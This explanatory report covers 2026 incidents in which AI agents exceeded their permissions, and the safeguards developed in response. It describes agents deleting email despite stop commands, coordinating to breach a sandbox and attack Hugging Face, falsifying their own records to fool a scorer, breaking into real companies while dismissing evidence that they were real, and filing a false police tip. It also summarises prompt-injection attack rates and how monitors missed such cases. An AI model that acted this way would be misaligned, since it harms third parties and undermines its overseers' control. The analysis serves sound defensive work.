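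Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, spent weeks trying an OpenClaw agent on a small test inbox before using it on her real one in February 2026. In her account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent ran on a Mac mini and could delete mail as well as read it. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue believes the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting old emails in bulk. She sent it four messages in three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept going until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

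The rule about waiting existed only as text in the conversation. An agent that only suggests deletions doesn't need permission to make them, so read-only access would have prevented the accident no matter what the summary left out. The weeks of testing gave false reassurance because the test inbox was too small to trigger the problem.

Reports differ on the damage. Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. The compaction explanation rests on Yue's own account, and she wasn't certain of it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. Compaction also can't explain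 why the agent ignored the messages she had just sent telling it to stop.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness can't be used in that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox without internet access, but the sandboxes all shared a service for installing software packages.

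On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used that service to leave a request for help. Other agents found the request and replied, and the exchange grew into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. They then attacked Hugging Face using login details that its users had left exposed online and further flaws in its software.

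The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed, from reading the ExploitGym paper, that a scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

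OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to agents searching for solutions online. Both explanations could be true if agents first went to outside services to look for solutions, then kept working after they had the answers because of their mistaken belief about the scorer. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

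Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One stopped for this reason, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took the message as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, but this did little to restrain the group, and over 90% of the agents active on the board during the main attack joined it.

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It also hadn't applied its monitoring of written reasoning to these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it has improved its monitoring since the incident, with the benefit of hindsight.

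OpenAI staff missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led responders to a similar message board in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity then caused an outage on 4 July. Repairing the service erased the messages, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. The managers handling the outage hadn't understood that agents were communicating with one another.

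The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

In OpenAI's follow-up tests, using ChatGPT's scaffold, with its standing instructions, could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, the choice of scaffold hardly changed how often agents overstepped. ChatGPT's scaffold may include protections that the benchmark's scaffolds lacked, and OpenAI measured much more extreme behaviour. OpenAI was assessing its own product, so its figure needs outside confirmation.

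### Claude's four break-ins

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three, and the company found a fourth in August. In each case, a Claude model was supposed to break into a fictional company's computers to find a flag. Anthropic told the model that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected to the internet. The instructions also put no limits on where the model could look.

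Three models caused the incidents that Anthropic examined in most detail:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, but it carried on, sometimes reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security firm, and the model used credentials from it to get into the firm's database.
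- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had properly checked the internet connection or watched the runs as they happened. The models also lacked the protections against hacking that Anthropic adds before release.

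In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, since the models had received false information. It was also encouraged that the newest model, a research model, had stopped by itself. Anthropic had changed its mind by September, after its researchers reran the models from points partway through the incidents, sometimes changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 continued to attack even when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model continued in most reruns, so its original decision to stop was probably luck.

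The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the original run, without the preceding conversation. These copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless about possible harm and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, which Anthropic calls "biased reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 reasoned during the run that the date on the systems, 2026, proved someone had staged them.

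Opus 4.7 responded better to correction than Mythos 5, and went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. A clearer statement of the limits might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but perhaps not the one involving Mythos 5.

### A Medicare portal and a police tip form

The next two incidents began with much more ordinary tasks. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). It had internet access and got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files on the portal.

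OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed any individual's records. The late disclosure caused at least as much anger as the access itself. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the access to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to Services Australia to 10 September. Prime minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in a speech at the United Nations later that month and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the delay. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that the incident may also have affected three other government systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that point to delays in Canberra as well.

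In October, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions on real websites. The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to the report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

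On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the police department's form to submit a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it. The practical harm was therefore slight, but a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

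Other Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers or bypassed restrictions to obtain data available only for a fee. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

A list of forbidden actions protects only against the actions its writer thought of. The instructions to Haiku covered the obvious dangers of browsing, but no one had foreseen a model inventing a witness statement. A rule that let the model submit forms only on approved test sites would have covered this case without anyone foreseeing it.

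### Persistence, mistaken beliefs and late discovery

In most of these incidents, an agent kept pursuing its task after a sensible person would have stopped to ask. The same persistence helps make agents useful for long jobs. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents, and agents running on that model rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible.

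The attack gives some support to the theory of instrumental convergence. Agents collected passwords, internet access and administrator rights because these might help with almost any ExploitGym task. But agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success, to gather information for the others. Simple self-preservation does not easily explain this, though many of the volunteers had little working time left or already expected the scorer to reject them.

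Mistaken beliefs made the models' persistence more dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were wrong about how OpenAI would score them, and the Claude models treated real companies as part of an exercise. More accurate information would have helped in both cases, but the reruns of Mythos 5 show that it isn't always enough.

The agents also had access that their tasks didn't require. Anthropic's hacking tests needed no internet connection, and Yue's agent didn't need to delete anything. The shared package service is a less obvious example because agents did need to install software, but they didn't need a service that let them contact one another.

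Finally, the people affected often learned what had happened only months later.

| Incident | When it happened | When the affected party found out | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yue's inbox | February | While it was happening | Minutes |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July, from its own security work | About two days |
| First three Claude incidents | From April | From 27 July, when Anthropic began contacting them | Over three months at most |
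| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, from OpenAI | 84 days |
| Police tip form | 18 July | 7 October, from Anthropic | 81 days |

The date in the last row comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Incidents were discovered quickly only where the affected party noticed the problem itself. Hugging Face had locked the agents out and announced the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own tests on 20 July.

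### Did the agents "go rogue"?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Some press coverage of Anthropic's incidents disputed the idea that a machine had escaped. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* notes that Claude didn't copy itself or try to escape Anthropic's control. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to the test environment, which "lied to the model by accident". On this view, the main lesson is to engineer tests carefully, by disconnecting them from the internet, stating the limits and watching the logs.

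Several facts support this view. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. It also judged that a correctly isolated environment would have prevented all four incidents. The word "rogue" suggests a model with its own agenda, and could lead people to overlook the simpler failures that made each incident possible.

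A misconfigured network explains how Claude reached the real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking one it had recognised as real, or why Mythos 5 dismissed evidence that other copies of the model could interpret correctly. The engineering explanation is weaker still for the Hugging Face attack, where the agents broke through the isolation themselves. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than the staff.

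In another case, the testers gave the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during this test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to conduct an attack. That may be true of Claude's most serious attacks, but the Medicare agent entered a restricted system while doing health research.

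"Recklessness" fits the evidence better than rebellion or a simple technical fault. The distinction matters in practice because better isolation limits the damage a reckless agent can do, but only changing the model makes it less reckless. Anthropic tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The models behaved harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

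### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues provide the most detailed outside account of any of these incidents. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions with them in advance. They could examine what the agents did and why, but not how training produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.

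Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't run the research model that led the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say these restrictions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, though they acknowledge in a footnote that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and editing decisions.

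The volume of text was another difficulty, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. About 5% of the attackers had run on the same model. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. They found no case of it lying but couldn't rule this out. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified. All the examples they found were small tests that were easy to spot, but more careful falsifications would have been harder to find.

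Anthropic's searches show how easily a serious incident can escape notice. The first covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into outside systems, or about one in 23,500. The runs were all hacking tests, and many may never have had a working internet connection, so this rate doesn't apply to agents in general. The count was also incomplete, because the search had left out the runs that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic came across those runs while gathering transcripts for METR, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

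One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Developers cannot rely on victims to report such cases either. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the three organisations in the July report by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

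## Isolation, narrow permissions and rules on data flow

Several safeguards limit what an agent's actions can reach, so they work regardless of the model's goals or beliefs. For example, a model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise can't attack that company from a computer with no internet connection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it goes further than the user wanted, it makes an honest mistake, it follows an attacker's instructions, or it has a goal of its own. A limit on access covers all four without anyone having to work out which one applies.

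In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested what happens when an attacker fools the user instead of the model. The researcher persuaded a colleague to give Claude Code a task with a harmful step buried in it, and Claude sent out login details for a cloud service in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that checking whether the agent was following its user's instructions could not have caught the problem, because the agent was following them. Blocking unapproved network traffic or keeping the login details out of the agent's reach would have prevented the leak.

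### Sandboxes

The sandbox in Claude Code lets the agent change files only in its working folder. It sends all network traffic through a proxy, a separate program that allows connections only to approved addresses. The operating system enforces the same limits on any program the agent starts, so the agent can't get around them by writing a script.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that file and network limits depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

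A sandbox stops an agent from damaging files elsewhere on the computer or contacting a stranger's server, but it doesn't protect the files inside it. It also prevents any work that needs an unapproved address or program, and someone has to configure each exception. In return, the agent can do more without asking for permission. Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer permission prompts with the sandbox on.

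A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, is stricter. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside one and could access only the folders its user had chosen. But the product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and used the virtual machine only for running the agent's code. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't inspect the virtual machine.

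A network limit can still let data leak through an approved address. Someone outside Anthropic reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork upload a user's files to a stranger's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic to work. The proxy now rejects requests that don't carry the session's own credential.

An inbox agent has the same problem with its mail server. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email, an attacker can get private data out in an ordinary-looking message. A sandbox therefore protects the user's computer from an inbox agent much better than it protects the mailbox.

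### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. For the inbox agent, that might be permission to read and label mail for the next hour. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends credentials that work for one task and soon expire. With such credentials, a user who lets the agent answer mail during a holiday doesn't have to remember to withdraw the permission afterwards.

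It is safer still if the agent never holds the real credential. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, its sandbox contains only a limited credential for GitHub. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the agent is sending its changes to the right place, then adds the real credential.

Narrow permissions stop an agent from overstepping in ways its owner can describe in advance, such as deleting when it should only read. They also limit the damage from mistakes, since an agent with read-only access can't wipe a customer database it mistakes for a test copy. The drawback is that the agent has to stop whenever the job turns out to need more access. If the inbox agent needs a new label but can't create one, it has to wait for help.

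Permissions also need upkeep. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connection change data. Two permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together, such as reading private records and sending messages. Withdrawing access can take two steps, because stopping an agent may leave its credentials valid, and cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

### Reversible actions

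Many errors do little harm if someone can undo them. The best-developed way to do this is version control, which programmers use to record each change to their code. Claude Code's auto mode has a second model review the agent's riskier actions, but lets the agent edit project files without review because people can inspect those edits later. OpenAI suggests letting a coding agent propose a change but not merge it into the main version. The inbox agent could move newsletters to the bin instead of deleting them, and save its replies as drafts. Cowork can open a folder in a mode that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them, although the agent could still destroy a file's contents by overwriting it.

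Backups and version control protect against almost any damage to files, including kinds nobody foresaw, as long as someone notices in time and the agent can't destroy the backup too. Backups take up storage, and someone has to check occasionally that restoring them works. Nothing can recall a leaked document, however, and a payment may be hard to get back. Drafts leave part of the job to the user, who still has to read and send all 40 replies if the agent writes 40.

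### Spending and rate limits

Limits on how much an agent can spend, or how often it can act, reduce the damage from repeated errors. If an agent can take at most r harmful actions an hour and its user notices after t hours, it will have taken at most r × t. An inbox agent limited to 20 deletions an hour can delete only 60 messages in three hours. But the same limit slows legitimate bulk work, since clearing 5,000 old newsletters would take more than ten days. It also doesn't reduce the harm from a single serious error, such as sending one email containing the company's bank details.

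OpenAI recommends enforcing payment limits in the payment system itself, outside the agent's control. The total needs a limit as well as each payment, or many small payments could add up to a large loss. Such limits take few resources to run, but someone has to set them and adjust them as the work changes.

Limits on suppliers and amounts also can't ensure that a payment is part of the job. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

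### Why prompt injection is hard to prevent

Prompt injections are hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads. They work because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text and has learned to follow instructions written in ordinary language. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all end up in the same context window. Scaffolds label where each piece came from, but the labels are part of the same stream, and nothing forces the model to take them into account.

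Developers can train models to ignore hostile instructions, or they can filter what the models read. Both help, but an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 5% or 6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in filters. A filter called PIGuard blocked every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded after another model had spent six rounds improving them. The filter also removed harmless material that the agent needed. With no attack, it cut the share of tasks completed from 66.7% to 43.9%.

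Vague requests were especially risky. When the user told the agent to do whatever an outside document asked, 13 of 24 improved attacks got past PIGuard, compared with 22 of 127 when the user fully specified the task. If the agent is supposed to take instructions from the document, an attack can look like one of them.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't try to recognise hostile text. Instead, it keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

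- A planner, which is a model that sees the user's request but no untrusted content, writes the whole plan as a short program.
- A reader, which is a model with no tools, extracts information from untrusted content when the plan requires it.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with where it came from and who may see it.
- Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

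Suppose the user writes, "Send Bob the file he asked for", and the file contains a hostile note telling the agent to send the payroll folder to a stranger. The planner might write these six steps:

| Step | Result | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Look up Bob in the user's contacts | Bob's address | Trusted |
| 2. Fetch Bob's latest message | The message | Untrusted |
| 3. Have the reader find which file he wants | "Autumn budget" | Untrusted |
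| 4. Fetch that file | The file, including the note | Untrusted; Bob may see it |
| 5. Have the reader describe the file in a sentence | Text for the email | Untrusted; Bob may see it |
| 6. Email the file and the sentence to Bob | The policy checks the labels, then the email goes out | – |

If an ordinary agent opened the file, the note would enter its context window and might change what it did next. Here the planner finishes before the file is opened. The reader sees the note at step 5, but the reader has no tools, so the worst it can do is write a misleading sentence. At step 6, the policy check confirms that the address is trusted and Bob may see the file.

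The labels matter more if Bob isn't in the user's contacts. The plan might have the reader look for his address in a group chat, where an attacker could have posted a false one. The agent could then follow the right plan and still send the file to the wrong person. The policy prevents this by blocking the email, because the address is labelled untrusted. It would also block the email if the address were correct, so the user would have to step in.

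The reader could also pick the wrong file at step 3, perhaps because an attacker had posed as Bob in the chat. The policy would catch this only if Bob had no right to see that file.

### What CaMeL costs

The latest figures come from Xu, Liu and Nakayama's *CapLite* (2026), which tested CaMeL in November with 15 open models, most of them small. With CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded (0.14%), compared with 16.7% without a defence. But when nobody was attacking, the agents completed 24.9% of their tasks with CaMeL, compared with 59.4% without it. They also used more than three times as many tokens. Small models often failed to write an executable plan, and one failed in 68% of runs.

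Ma and colleagues tested five other models in June, using their improved attacks:

| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Attacks that succeeded: CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
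| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL made GPT-4o-mini far more secure. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted most attacks, and CaMeL lowered their success rate by 1.3 percentage points while reducing the share of tasks completed by almost 30 percentage points.

None of these is a leading model, and a stronger planner would probably lose less. But it wouldn't recover the whole loss, because some legitimate tasks violate the policies. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own extension of it on 97 tasks with no attacks, and both systems blocked the same 17.

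Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, which allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or object involved. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts, and CapLite used less than a fifth of CaMeL's tokens. But it completed only 28.1% of tasks when nobody was attacking. It would also have to prompt the user about Bob's file, because the user never named it.

### What CaMeL doesn't cover

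CaMeL can't carry out a request like "do whatever Bob's email asks", because the steps would depend on untrusted content. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes this loss of flexibility as the drawback of all such designs.

CaMeL is also weaker against false information than against false instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks that planted false data succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL, compared with 49.1% against an undefended agent. The attacks on CaMeL succeeded partly because the software lost the untrusted label when the reader extracted a value.

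Agents that work from screenshots are harder to protect because the planner can't predict what will appear on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write plans with many branches to cover events such as a cookie banner appearing. This approach retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could no longer add new actions, but a fake button could still send the agent down the wrong branch.

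Finally, CaMeL relies on its planner to interpret requests correctly. If the planner takes "tidy my inbox" as permission to delete everything, the labels may not stop it, because the request came from the user. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent on a security team, including one that disconnected a computer without first getting approval. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one of the seven. Their extension caught all of them because it checks the order of steps across the whole plan before anything runs. They chose plans that they expected CaMeL to miss, so the score is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. But AuthorizationBench showed that agents often overstep even without an attacker.

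### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule that doesn't require a new kind of scaffold. Unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

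An ordinary inbox agent has all three, so a hostile email could make it forward private messages to the attacker. Meta suggests removing any one of them. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The last option is the most practical for most people, since an agent that ignores strangers would miss a lot of useful mail.

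The rule is easy to apply but crude, and Meta gives no test results for it. It addresses the worst effects of prompt injection and, as Meta acknowledges, doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that reads only trusted mail could still delete everything in the mailbox by mistake. Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent reloads notes that contain a prompt injection. Meta expects that some useful agents, such as those that run unsupervised in the background, won't fit the rule easily.

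### The Trajectory Labs test

If models learned to resist prompt injection almost completely, burdensome designs like CaMeL would be harder to justify. The strongest evidence that this is happening is a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs and reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the loss of private data.

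| Product and mode | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Most of the difference between the products seems to come from the models, because Claude did better with no checks than GPT-5.6 Sol did with an automatic reviewer. The testers supplied their own browser connection, so the results leave out the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

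If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% (at 95% confidence) despite the score of zero. If the ten tries at each scenario usually turn out the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent attempts, and the limit rises to about 4%. The testers also developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 instead of adapting them to the models in the table, and Ma and colleagues' results show how much adapting can help an attacker.

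Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asked for more independent confirmation and still preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Later in August, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it got past auto mode 80% of the time. The attack doesn't contradict the July result, because the model never followed hidden instructions as it would in a usual prompt injection. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the automatic reviewer blocked Claude's attempt. Rehberger advises running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords within reach, which would limit the damage even if the model and its reviewer both missed the attack.

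## Approval by people and by automatic reviewers

A sandbox or a narrow permission can only enforce limits that someone sets in advance. If an inbox agent needs to delete mail, no network rule can distinguish a newsletter the user has finished with from one they meant to keep. Someone has to judge the particular action, and until recently that was nearly always the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the tool's original default mode, in which it asked for permission before every shell command and file change.

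Several coding agents can now send these requests to a second model, an automatic reviewer, as Claude Code does in auto mode. This mode became the default on most subscription plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it has since become the built-in starting mode on every plan. The change improves safety only if the reviewer is a better check than the person it replaces.

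### How people treat permission prompts

Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these requests are harmless and a careful person would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows they are willing to say no. But a plan is easier to object to than a request to run the tests, because there are usually several reasonable ways to do a job.

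Users' settings are clearer evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so no one reviews the agent's actions. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent almost complete freedom because it can write the program itself.

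In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which cancelled out the time the agent saved.

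Developers who carefully review the code their agents write may still approve the agents' actions with little scrutiny. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). Heavier use of agents might explain some of that, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used them.

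Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that asking a person for approval more often can make an agent less safe. Suppose one system sends its user five requests a day and another sends 500. By the 300th request, the second user is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a malicious action is more likely to get through. These numbers are invented, but an experiment by Anthropic measured a similar effect.

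### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what the testers knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer.

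The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Reviewer blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Reviewer allowed** | 6 | 110 |

If an agent attempted 20 dangerous actions like these, about 17 would get past the testers (20 × 0.864) and about 2 would get past the automatic reviewer (20 × 0.11). Using both would barely improve on the reviewer alone, since at least one of them blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to judge.

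Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. Sending them fewer prompts would have helped, but most of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. Anthropic sells the reviewer it was testing and paid for the study. The testers had no stake in the code, so a bad command couldn't hurt them, whereas a developer might look harder at one that could wipe their own database. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because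 a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%.

The study also didn't compare the reviewer with experts who read every command. Anthropic had acknowledged in March that for people who review each action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". But the testers could have caught five times as many commands as they did and still done worse than the reviewer. Willison agreed that automatic review is better than constantly asking people, but noted that it still misses 11%.

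Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they could differ even if harm was equally common across all sessions in each mode.

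### How an automatic reviewer works

Anthropic described the design of auto mode in March 2026. Each action goes through up to four steps:

1. The scaffold lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review.
2. For most other actions, a fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags an action, the reviewer looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
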